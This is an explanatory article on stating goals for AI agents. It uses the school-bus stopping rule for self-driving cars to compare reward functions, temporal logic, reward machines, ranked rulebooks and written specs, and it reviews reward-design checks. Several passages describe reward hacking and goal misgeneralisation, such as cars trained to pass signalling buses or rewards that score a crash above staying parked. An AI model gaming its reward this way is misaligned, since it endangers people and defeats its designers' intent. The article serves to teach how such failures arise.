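# Stating Goals for AI Agents and Handling Changes of Context, with Evidence from Self-Driving Cars

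## What it means to give an agent a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a result. Chess programs, self-driving cars and language models that book flights are all agents. People state agents' goals in many forms, including a score to maximise, a logical formula, a ranked list of rules, or a paragraph of English. The goal as written down is the agent's *specification*. The agent then acts on this specification in situations that its writers did not have in mind.

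Computer scientists do not agree on a definition of "agent". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything with sensors and a means of acting, including a thermostat. A narrower one from 2023 requires the system to work towards goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". That condition makes agents useful, but it also makes their goals hard to write. The designers of a self-driving car, for example, state what they want in general terms and leave the car to work out what to do at each junction.

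Self-driving cars are useful for studying the problem because companies run them on public roads and authorities investigate their failures. A car must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and must not stop for a parked, empty one. This rule alone shows most of the difficulties, and driverless cars have broken it in real traffic.

### One short drive

Suppose a car is heading for an address at the end of a street, and a school bus is stopped halfway along with its red lights flashing. At each time step, the car is in some *state* (here, where it is and whether the bus's lights are flashing) and takes an *action* (wait or drive). A *reward function* assigns a number to each step: −1 for the time used, +10 for arriving, and −50 for driving past the bus while its lights are flashing.

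| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | behind the bus, signal on | wait | −1 |
| 2 | behind the bus, signal on | wait | −1 |
| 3 | behind the bus, signal off | drive | −1 |
| 4 | past the bus | drive, and arrive | +9 |

The sequence of states and actions in the run is a *trajectory*. The sum of its rewards, here 6, is the *return*. A *policy* maps what the agent observes to what it does. In this drive, the policy was to wait while the signal is on and drive otherwise. A car that always drives would arrive in two steps with a return of −42. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase its return.

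The standard mathematical form of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. It has five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

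A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, … with the return

G = R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + …

and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected G. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum, as in the table.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into P, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The state therefore has to include everything that matters. If the designers leave out the bus's signal, no policy can treat a flashing bus differently from one that isn't flashing, however long the training runs.

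The best policy also depends on P. Suppose the signal has a probability q of turning off at each step. The expected wait is then 1/q steps, with a total penalty of 1/q, while driving past at once incurs a fixed penalty of 50. If q is below 2 per cent, the expected wait is longer than 50 steps, so the best policy under this reward function is to pass the bus, even though the designers meant to prohibit it.

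### Wanted, written and learned

Three things can differ here: what people want, what they write down, and what the trained agent pursues.

Without the −50 term, the reward function still returns 6 for waiting for the bus, but it now returns 8 for driving straight past. A car trained on this version will pass school buses even though the training worked perfectly, because the reward function does not express what the designers wanted. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when an agent scores well through behaviour its designers did not want.

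Now put the −50 back, and suppose that in every training drive each school bus on the street happened to have its signal on. A policy of stopping for the signal and a policy of stopping for any school bus give the same trajectories and the same returns, so nothing in the training favours one over the other. If the car comes out with the policy of stopping for any school bus, it will sit behind a parked, empty one until somebody moves it. The specification was correct and the agent learned something else that fitted, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. (To say that a network "pursues" a goal is shorthand. What anyone can observe is a policy, and the learned goal is the description that best predicts what the policy does, in new situations as well as old ones.)

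The two faults need different repairs. Rewriting the specification does not help if it was correct and the car learned the wrong lesson from it. If the specification is bad, more varied training drives will only make the car follow it more closely.

### What the school-bus rule leaves out

The rule on stopping for school buses is much longer in the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* than the one-sentence version most drivers would say they know. A driver approaching from either direction must stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped on the highway to receive or discharge a student and is operating its visual signal. The driver may move again once the bus resumes motion, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the visual signal is no longer on. A driver need not stop if the bus is on a separate roadway. Roadways count as separate if a physical barrier, a space closed to vehicles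 or a dividing section built to impede traffic lies between them, but a left-turn lane does not make them separate. On a controlled-access highway, a driver also need not stop for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross.

Even this leaves gaps. At a stop sign, a Texas driver must yield unless a police officer directs the driver to proceed. The section on emergency vehicles has a similar exception, but the school-bus section has none. A lawyer would look elsewhere in the law for a general duty to obey the police, but an engineer who copied only the school-bus section would build a car that makes no exception for an officer waving traffic past the bus.

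Broken signals are a worse problem. The code requires drivers to stop at a traffic light with no lamp lit, yield, and go when it is safe, but the school-bus section has no similar instruction. The duty to stop begins only when the bus is operating its signal, so a literal reader could drive past a bus with dead lamps while children are getting off. If the stop arm is stuck out on an empty bus, none of the three conditions for moving again will ever be met. Strictly, the duty never arose, because no student was getting on or off, but a driver behind the bus cannot see that. School buses also stop when no children are getting on or off. *DPS Reminds Drivers of Traffic Dangers Associated with New School Year*, a notice from the Texas Department of Public Safety, includes the reminder that they must stop at every railway crossing.

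All of that concerns one state. *State Laws on School Bus Passing* (Wright, Smith and colleagues, 2024), written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, reviews the laws of 54 jurisdictions as of April 2022. All 54 require a driver coming from behind the bus to stop. Whether a driver coming from the front must stop depends on the road.

| Where the driver is | Must stop | Depends on number of lanes | Need not stop |
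|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the bus, any road | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Facing the bus, undivided road | 42 | 12 | 0 |
| Facing the bus, divided road | 5 | 9 | 40 |

The lane thresholds also differ. Most of the twelve set theirs at four lanes, Utah sets it at five, and Washington requires oncoming drivers to stop only on two-lane roads. The rule has also changed over time. A model traffic code of 1934 required drivers to slow to 10 miles per hour, a later version required them to stop and then go, and the present laws require them to stay stopped until the signal ends. People had to keep rewriting the rule even though they wanted much the same thing throughout, for children to cross the road safely.

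Human drivers do not know the full rule either. NHTSA's *Driver Knowledge of School Bus Passing Laws* (2024) showed 3,557 drivers animated scenes and asked what their state's law required. Over 90 per cent answered correctly for two-lane roads, but only about 18 per cent did when the bus was across a physical median. Many of those who got the harder scenes wrong said they should stop and stay stopped, so the mistakes tended to be cautious. A car trained to imitate these drivers would still copy their mistakes.

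### Where the difficulty comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener recognized the general problem before machines could cause much of it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. Later writers tend to quote this warning without the condition about interruption. Wiener worried about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on a war game with the wrong rules for victory could win on points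 at the cost of the country itself. More computing power does not solve this problem and may well make it worse, since a faster machine leaves people less time to notice that the purpose was wrong.

Two problems from the logic-based AI of the following decades explain why the purpose so often is wrong, or at least incomplete.

The *frame problem* is the problem of stating what an action changes without having to list everything it leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) encountered it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* while trying to prove that a person who looks up a number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed until they added that someone who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book. With n actions and m changeable facts, they might need mn such statements. For a car with 20 manoeuvres and 500 facts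 to track, that would be 10,000 statements such as "changing lane does not switch off the bus's lights".

Logicians found ways to write a general default instead (nothing changes unless something is known to change it), and according to *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical version is more or less solved. Philosophers still argue over the wider problem of how a system works out which of the many things it knows are relevant to what it is doing. Computing power alone does not solve this, because the hard part is knowing what to retrieve. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but its speed does not explain how anyone would know to look up those two things.

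The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all the conditions under which an action will succeed. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and of matching size, and someone will always think of another condition to add. McCarthy also imagined giving a listener the old puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The listener suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. If McCarthy rules out bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter, and even when told the solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak.

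McCarthy was writing about what an action needs to work, while the school-bus rule is about what a driver ought to do, but both have an open-ended list of exceptions. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. Someone using it assumes that nothing prevents the use of the boat unless the known facts imply that something does, and withdraws that conclusion if a new fact implies otherwise. This is a sensible way to reason, and people do it all the time. But as McCarthy admitted, whether the conclusion is right depends on the facts used to reach it.

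That is also why more computing power does not remove the qualification problem. McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into a part that represents the world and a part that searches the representation for an answer. A faster computer improves the search, but the search cannot find the police officer in the road if the representation doesn't include the officer.

Hardly anyone now builds a self-driving car by writing axioms. A network trained on millions of miles of driving learns many unstated conditions from its data, and its designers do not face the frame problem in its 1969 form in their daily work. This is real progress, and it comes from the data as much as from the computation. But training cannot settle the choice between two rules that agree on every example. The car that had seen only flashing buses had this problem, and training it for ten times as long on the same drives would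 not have solved it.

### Context

Most of the conditions missing from the school-bus rule are facts about the situation that change what the car should do. Such facts make up the *context*, whether or not the agent can observe them directly.

A goal that is right in one context can be wrong in another because its author assumed the first context without saying so. "Stop for a school bus with its signal on" is right on a two-lane street in any of the 54 jurisdictions. But a car that stops in a fast lane for a bus on the far side of a concrete median may be hit from behind, and stopping there protects no child. Sometimes nothing on the road marks the change in context. Wright and colleagues' survey of the laws shows that a driver facing a stopped bus across a median must stop in New York but, over the state line in New Jersey, need only slow to 10 miles per hour.

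Wiener had noticed a small version of this in programs that played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who wrote them, but they were clumsy at finishing a game they had nearly won. They valued positions the same way throughout the game, which no longer worked well once few pieces were left. Wiener suggested having the machine work out a separate policy for that stage.

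This works in checkers because anyone can count the pieces. On a road, the designers first have to decide which features mark a new context, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that such a list could ever be finished. If a system recognises a context by its relevant features, it needs a wider context to determine which features are relevant, and it must recognise that context in turn. The reward function from the short drive has this problem. A bus with a jammed stop arm and a bus whose driver is slowly lowering a wheelchair lift may both keep their signals on for a very long time. The state in that example records only the car's position and the signal, so the car cannot distinguish the two buses. With a penalty of 50, it will eventually pass both, and with an infinite penalty it will wait behind both for ever. No penalty gets both cases right, because the state does not record why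 the signal is still on.

Giving a car a goal therefore involves several steps, in a rough order. The designers choose a form for the goal and check what they have written before training an agent on it. They train the agent, decide what it can detect about its situation, and decide when it should switch policies. Once the car is driving, someone has to examine its behaviour and find out what that behaviour actually depended on.

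## Choosing a form in which to state the goal

A car that encounters a stopped school bus while driving to an address has two types of goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) calls reaching the address a *transient* goal, because the car can drop it on arrival. Not passing the bus while it is signalling is an *invariant* goal, which the car must respect at all times. The car needs the transient goal because it could satisfy the invariant one by staying parked, and it needs the invariant goal so that it doesn't pass the bus to reach the address.

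The school-bus rule, "Never pass a signalling bus", applies on every drive, but the duty to wait that it creates lasts only while the signal is on. Forms for stating goals differ a good deal in how they handle this combination of a permanent rule and a temporary duty.

### A goal state

The simplest form is a list of facts that should be true at the end. In classical planning, the branch of AI that uses this form, a set F of facts describes the world. Each action is defined by its preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. The goal G is a subset of F. A plan is any sequence of actions that ends in a state containing all of G, and the best plan is usually the shortest. If G = {at the address}, the best plan is to drive straight past the bus.

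To include the bus, the writer has to express what the car did along the way as a fact about the final state. Suppose "the car has not passed a signalling bus" is true at the start, driving past a signalling bus makes it false, and no action makes it true again. If G also contains this fact, the shortest plan includes waiting for the bus to stop signalling. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) note in *Goal Alignment* that planners can translate constraints on the route into facts about the final state in this way. But if the bus's stop arm is jammed, no plan can achieve G, and a list of facts does not indicate which one to give up.

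### A reward function

A reward function gives every trajectory a score, including the bad ones, so the car always has a best option. But the writer must choose the size of each penalty. The reward function from the short drive penalized passing a signalling bus as much as 50 extra time steps, and the Texas code offers no guidance on choosing that number.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that for some tasks, no reward function works if it depends only on the present step. The paper's example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose, similarly, that a school bus drives past two stops, A and then B, and should pick up children at exactly one of them, no matter which. The state records only which stop the bus is at. Let a and b be the rewards for stopping at A and B, and a′ and b′ the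 rewards for driving through.

| At A | At B | Return | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | drive through | a + b′ | yes |
| drive through | stop | a′ + b | yes |
| stop | stop | a + b | no |
| drive through | drive through | a′ + b′ | no |

The returns of the two wanted policies add up to a + a′ + b + b′, and so do the returns of the two unwanted ones. Because the totals are equal, the wanted policies can't both score higher than both unwanted ones. Discounting only multiplies b and b′ by γ, so the argument still holds.

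The difficulty is that the right action at B depends on what the bus did at A. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. A reward function determines the best actions in each state separately, so any policy that mixes the actions of two best policies is also a best policy. The goal "always go in the same direction" cannot be expressed as such a reward function for the same reason, since a policy that mixes "always north" and "always east" changes direction.

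Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in tiny environments (typically four states and three actions). In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. This is weak evidence of how often designers run into the problem, because the sets were random and not tasks that anyone had asked for. Another of their theorems matters more for changes of context. A task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both. A designer who doesn't know where the car will drive may therefore have no correct reward function to write.

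### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply is to enlarge the state. If the state at B also includes whether the bus stopped at A, the designer can give +1 for stopping at B after driving through A, +1 for driving through B after stopping at A, and 0 otherwise. This works with three states instead of two.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a step-by-step reward exists exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice between gambles. The fifth, which is new, allows an earlier step to reduce how much one future is preferred to another, but not to reverse the preference. The two-stop task breaks this axiom because stopping at A reverses the preference between stopping and driving through at B.

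If only the four standard axioms hold, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, and computing it may require remembering all of it. With two actions available at each step, twenty steps allow more than a million histories, and an agent cannot try them all.

The school-bus rule can also violate continuity, one of the standard axioms. Suppose a designer prefers arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to passing a signalling bus. Continuity requires that some gamble between arriving on time and passing the bus be exactly as good as arriving late, so the designer must accept some risk of passing the bus for the sake of punctuality. If the designer refuses the gamble however small the risk, no reward function can express that preference.

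### A temporal-logic formula

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if": next, always (□), eventually (◇) and until (U). A formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory. The drive past the school bus looks like this:

□((bus signalling ahead ∧ ¬separate roadway) → (¬pass U released)) ∧ ◇(at the address)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and "released" means the bus has moved off, its driver has waved the car on, or the signal is off. The "always" part is the invariant goal and the "eventually" part is the transient one. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recommends splitting each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the car must do. Exceptions go into the premise, as the separate roadway does here. An exception for a police officer waving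 traffic past would go there too.

Writing the goal as a formula means deciding whether "until" requires the release to come eventually, a choice few people would notice in English. In standard LTL it does, so "¬pass U released" is false if the release never comes. If the stop arm jams, the formula is therefore false whatever the car does, and the car gains nothing by waiting. A weaker "until" permits waiting for ever. A sensible driver would instead look for children and then edge past.

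The writer also has to turn words into measurements. German law requires drivers to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead that is "large enough" to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a driving system built around a language model, replaces this with a distance calculated from the car's reaction time. Plain LTL cannot express lengths of time, as *TR2MTL* (2024) points out. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) works around this by treating "the indicator has been on for at least 3 seconds" as a single fact. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic put the times into the formula itself.

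A bigger limitation is that an LTL formula is either true or false, so it can't show how badly a car broke a rule. The formula is equally false whether the car passes one signalling bus or ten. Signal temporal logic helps because it measures how far a trajectory is from satisfying or breaking a rule, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025).

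LTL can also be too strict to train on. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) shows that a policy's LTL score can jump when the policy changes only slightly. Over an endless series of drives, a car with a one-in-a-million chance of passing each signalling bus will almost certainly pass one eventually, so it scores zero, the same as a car that passes every bus. This follows from the meaning of "always", but a car that learns by small improvements gets no guidance from such a score.

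### A reward machine

A *reward machine* adds a small memory to numerical rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events happen, and a reward function for each state. In the paper's example, an agent must bring coffee to an office. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office if it has already collected the coffee, and nothing if it hasn't.

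The school-bus rule needs memory because of the bus driver's wave. The wave lasts a second, and afterwards the car may pass lamps that are still flashing. The same step is an offence without the wave and legal after it. With the rewards from the short drive, including −1 for every step, a first attempt at the machine is:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | a bus ahead turns its signal on | held | 0 |
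| held | the car passes the bus | clear | −50 |
| held | signal off, bus moves, or driver waves the car on | released | 0 |
| released | the car passes the bus | clear | 0 |
| any | the car arrives | end | +10 |

This version has a mistake. If the bus moves off and the car follows it to the next stop, the machine is still in "released" when the signal comes on again, so the car can pass without a penalty. Adding a sixth row, from "released" back to "held" when a signal comes on, fixes this. Mistakes like this are much easier to find in a table with a few rows than in a page of reward code.

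The agent then learns a policy over pairs of an environment state and a machine state. The reward over these pairs is again an ordinary step-by-step one, so standard training methods work. Each pair is an enlarged state like the one described earlier, but the designer picks what to record, which avoids storing the whole history. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, described an algorithm that automatically enlarges the state from rewards written in temporal logic.

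Reward machines also have limits. They can count only up to a fixed limit, and the standard version outputs fixed numbers, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends it to noisy rewards. They also depend on a separate component to detect events. If that component misses the wave, the machine stays in "held" and penalises the car for obeying the wave.

### A ranked set of rules

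nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, used a form called a *rulebook*. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome here is the trajectory of the car together with those of all the other agents around it. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks worse than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks worse than x.

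The car uses the scores to choose what to do when it cannot avoid breaking a rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed, rather than giving a yes-or-no score. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. They do not rule out any outcome completely, because sometimes every option is bad and the car must still take one.

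Suppose a school bus extends its stop arm when a self-driving car is already too close to stop. A rulebook might rank harm to people as the worst violation, then passing a signalling bus (scored by the car's speed as it passes), then leaving the lane, then delay.

| Option | Harm to people | Speed past the bus | Leaves lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake and roll past | none | 10 km/h | no | 5 s |
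| carry on | none | 40 km/h | no | 0 s |
| swerve onto a crowded pavement | severe | does not pass | yes | 5 s |

The car should brake, because swerving is worse on the highest rule and carrying on is worse on the next one. An LTL formula would score braking and carrying on equally, since both pass the bus, and a reward function would have to set how many seconds are worth one km/h. But the ranking also treats passing the bus as worse than any delay, so if the bus's signal is jammed, the car waits forever, just as it would with an infinite penalty.

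Rulebooks also make the writer state ethical choices openly. In one example from Censi and colleagues, avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. A single ranking can also contain both invariant and transient goals. The example rules in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) include keeping clear of pedestrians at all times and reaching the destination.

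Censi and colleagues intended companies to start from a general rulebook and adapt it to each country. They proved that three changes preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the very bottom. The school-bus rule has to go near the top, where it can overturn existing preferences, because below "delay" it would only break ties between equally fast trajectories. The guarantee therefore does not cover this obvious local amendment. Inspecting the ranking also won't reveal in advance every conflict that the rules will produce on the road.

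### A document in ordinary language

AI companies now write long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how their language models should behave. A school-bus rule in this style might read: "Stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and wait until they are safe. If its signals seem broken, judge by whether children are nearby. Follow a police officer's directions." This rule covers the dead lamps, the jammed arm and the officer, none of which the statute covers, because it states its purpose and relies on the reader's judgement.

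This form lacks a definite test of whether a trajectory complies. Two readers can disagree about when the children are safe, and two versions of a language model can give different answers. Partly for this reason, *SanDRA* does not rely on putting traffic rules into the model's prompt. It treats such rules as open to ambiguous interpretation and instead checks the model's chosen manoeuvres against temporal-logic formulas.

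The writer also has to decide whose instructions prevail. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives instructions different levels of authority because its overarching goals are too broad to settle specific actions when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults. A hard rule stops the model from helping a user make a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult them as a joke. In a car, "do not pass a signalling school bus" would be a hard rule, and "drive gently" would be a default that a passenger late for a train could change.

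### What people get wrong

Many researchers, including Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), have assumed that ordinary people find goals easier to specify than rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this assumption, and its results did not support it. The study recruited people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course, and used three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each task, 15 participants watched videos of the desired behaviour and then specified it twice, once as a goal (a list of facts to achieve) and once as a reward (a table of scores). This gave 45 specifications of each type. Another 15 participants saw a specification and picked the video they thought matched it.

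| Study | Participants | Goals wrong | Rewards wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying, main study | 15 | 82% | 53% |
| Specifying, videos highlight facts that change | 5 | 27% | 33% |
| Specifying, suitcase task only, scores for facts alone | 15 | 33% | 33% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 7% | 9% |

The most common mistake with goals was to list facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, participants wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it puts the suitcase down at the end of the video. They were describing a procedure, whereas a goal state includes only what is true at the end. When new videos highlighted which facts had stopped being true, the error rate fell to about the same as for rewards.

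The gap in the main study is probably smaller than it looks, because the scoring was more lenient on rewards. Rani and colleagues marked a goal wrong if it left out a required fact, but they accepted a reward table that produced the right behaviour and also allowed other behaviours. These cases made up 9 per cent of the rewards, and counting them as wrong raises the error rate for rewards to 62 per cent. The samples were also small and the tasks had no element of chance. Even so, the study gives no evidence that goals are easier to get right. Participants still strongly preferred goals, and took about 80 per cent longer to write rewards. Expert engineers also make mistakes in reward functions, which they mostly design by trial and error.

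Mechergui and Sreedharan mainly argue that people write goals for the agent they imagine, which may differ from the one they have. This argument does not depend on which form is easier. In their example, a user asks a household robot for tea, expecting it to climb a ladder and fetch the good leaves. This robot cannot climb ladders and would have to get the good leaves some other way. Its best plan is to use the nearest leaves, which are the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. By their definition, a stated goal is misaligned if the agent has some plan that achieves what the user wrote but not what the user wanted. The same stated goal can therefore be misaligned for one agent but not for another.

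Asking "Is that all you want?" doesn't help, because the user left things out without realising there was anything to mention. Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot ask about particular facts instead, such as whether the user would mind tea made without water. The robot keeps the questions few by starting from a plan that the user believes would work. Everything the user wants must be among the facts that this plan would make true if the world worked as the user imagines.

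If the school-bus rule tells a car to wait "until the signal is off", the car could drive on too early. A flashing lamp is dark for part of every cycle, so a car that checks it in each camera frame could find the signal "off" within a second. An engineer who writes the rule this way imagines a car that perceives flashing lamps as people do. The formula, the reward machine and the rulebook would all contain this error, because they all depend on whether the signal is off.

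### Matching the form to the job

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formal ways of stating an objective and found none that was both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise, so the choice has to depend on the task. For example, linear temporal logic (LTL) and reward machines can each express tasks that the other cannot.

A goal state is enough when only the result matters and the agent can do little harm on the way. A reward function suits quantities that people would trade against each other, such as ride comfort and travel time. If someone has to establish afterwards whether the car obeyed the law, a temporal-logic formula gives a definite answer. A reward machine is better for training an agent on a task with stages, or with permissions that depend on earlier events. Ranked rules make sense when the agent cannot always obey every rule and the public has an interest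 in which one it breaks. Ordinary language is best when nobody can list every exception, provided the agent can interpret it reliably.

Designers can also combine these forms. Censi and colleagues allow the rules in a rulebook to be temporal-logic formulas or scores learned from data. For the school bus, a designer could reasonably state the legal duty as a formula near the top of a ranked list, and add a written statement of its purpose for the cases the formula gets wrong. Numerical rewards would then be needed only for matters such as time and comfort, where a badly chosen number does less damage.

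## Checking a stated goal before training on it

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before any car trains on it, by imagining a few drives, adding up the points each would earn, and checking whether the totals put the drives in a sensible order. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into eight checks. It applies them to 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving, and examines ten of these closely, mostly through correspondence with the researchers. The results are now dated, but the checks work on any reward function, and on the costs that a planner minimises, since a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

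| Check | Question | A failure in a school-bus car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | points for braking near a bus |
| 2. Preference | Does it rank two drives as people would? | passing the bus beats waiting |
| 3. Risk | How much danger does it accept before it prefers not to drive? | one illegal pass every 50 km is fine |
| 4. Loopholes | Does a trained car do something odd that raises its return? | circling the block to collect points for distance |
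| 5. Missing outcomes | Does a result that people care about have no term? | nothing for frightening the children |
| 6. Double counting | Do two terms measure the same result? | one penalty for passing a bus, another for breaking traffic law |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the numbers until the car behaved? | −50 chosen because one training run then looked right |
| 8. Incomplete description | Do the rewards, discount factor, time step and end of the drive all appear in writing? | no rule for when a drive behind a stuck bus ends |

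Failing any of checks 1 to 4 shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any other check is only a warning. The loophole check can only be done after a first training run, because it starts from a trajectory in which a trained car behaved oddly. The designer edits the trajectory just enough to remove the odd behaviour, then compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function encourages the behaviour.

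Only one of the ten papers gave all four items. The omissions matter because, for example, the return for a parked car that loses 0.1 points per step can't be calculated without knowing when the drive ends.

### Paying for the means

A car that earns points only for arriving may never arrive by chance, leaving it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add points for behaviour they expect to help, which is called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. In these papers, cars gained points for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and lost points for changing lane. These habits are reasonable, but each is wrong in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lane discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

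Suppose a designer gives a car 2 points each time it brakes near a school bus. A car that stops smoothly collects 2 points, and one that brakes, speeds up and brakes again collects 4.

There is a safe way to give hints. *Potential-based shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, such as a higher number nearer the destination, and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

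With γ = 1, the additions cancel and leave only Φ(end) − Φ(start). A car that circles the block gains on the way out and loses the same amount on the way back. If all drives start in the same place, and Φ has the same value wherever a drive ends, every drive gets the same total addition, so their ranking does not change. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for drives that never end. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping described it separately from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

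### A crash or a parked car

To check whether reward functions matched people's preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to estimate the return for each car, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher return.

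One of the seven rewards came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and took off at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1-km route, the crashed car scores 501 and the parked car 0. Training on this reward still discourages crashing, because a completed drive scores 1,003. But a dangerous drive scores higher than not driving at all.

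Knox and colleagues had to assume some details, such as a route length where a paper gave none. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Neither point changes the overall result much.

The same method works on less dramatic pairs. If cars earn points in proportion to the distance covered, a car that always drops its passenger off halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others. Knox and colleagues would prefer the service that cancels.

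### How much risk the reward accepts

Even a reward function that prefers a parked car to a certain crash may accept far too much risk. To measure this, take three trajectories, where A is worse than B and B is worse than C. For driving, A is the crash halfway, B is staying parked and C is arriving safely. The *indifference point* is the probability p at which a gamble between C and A is exactly as good as B:

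G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

At that point there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for each crash, and the crashed trip covers half the route. So the reward function is indifferent between parking and a driver with

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10-km trip, deducts K points for a crash halfway, and gives 0 for staying parked. Arriving scores 10 and crashing scores 5 − K, so parking beats a certain crash only if K is more than 5. At the indifference point,

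0 = 10p + (1 − p)(5 − K), so p/(1 − p) = (K − 5)/10

km per collision = ((K − 5)/10 + 0.5) × 10 = K

At 1 point per kilometre, the collision penalty equals the number of kilometres a car must average between collisions to break even, regardless of trip length. A penalty of 50 is five times what a 10-point trip earns, but a car that crashes every 50 km still breaks even. Likewise, a car that passes a signalling school bus every 50 km breaks even if the penalty for doing so is 50 points.

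Knox and colleagues compared their results with police-reported collisions in the United States. Their figures imply that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives about 2,000 km per collision, and a sober one about 75,000 km.

| Driver or reward function | Km per collision | K needed to demand this |
|---|---|---|
| Second-strictest published reward | 0.11 | 0.11, if parking already beats a crash |
| Strictest published reward | 1.02 | 1.02, if parking already beats a crash |
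| Drunk 16–17-year-old | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Sober 16–17-year-old | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |

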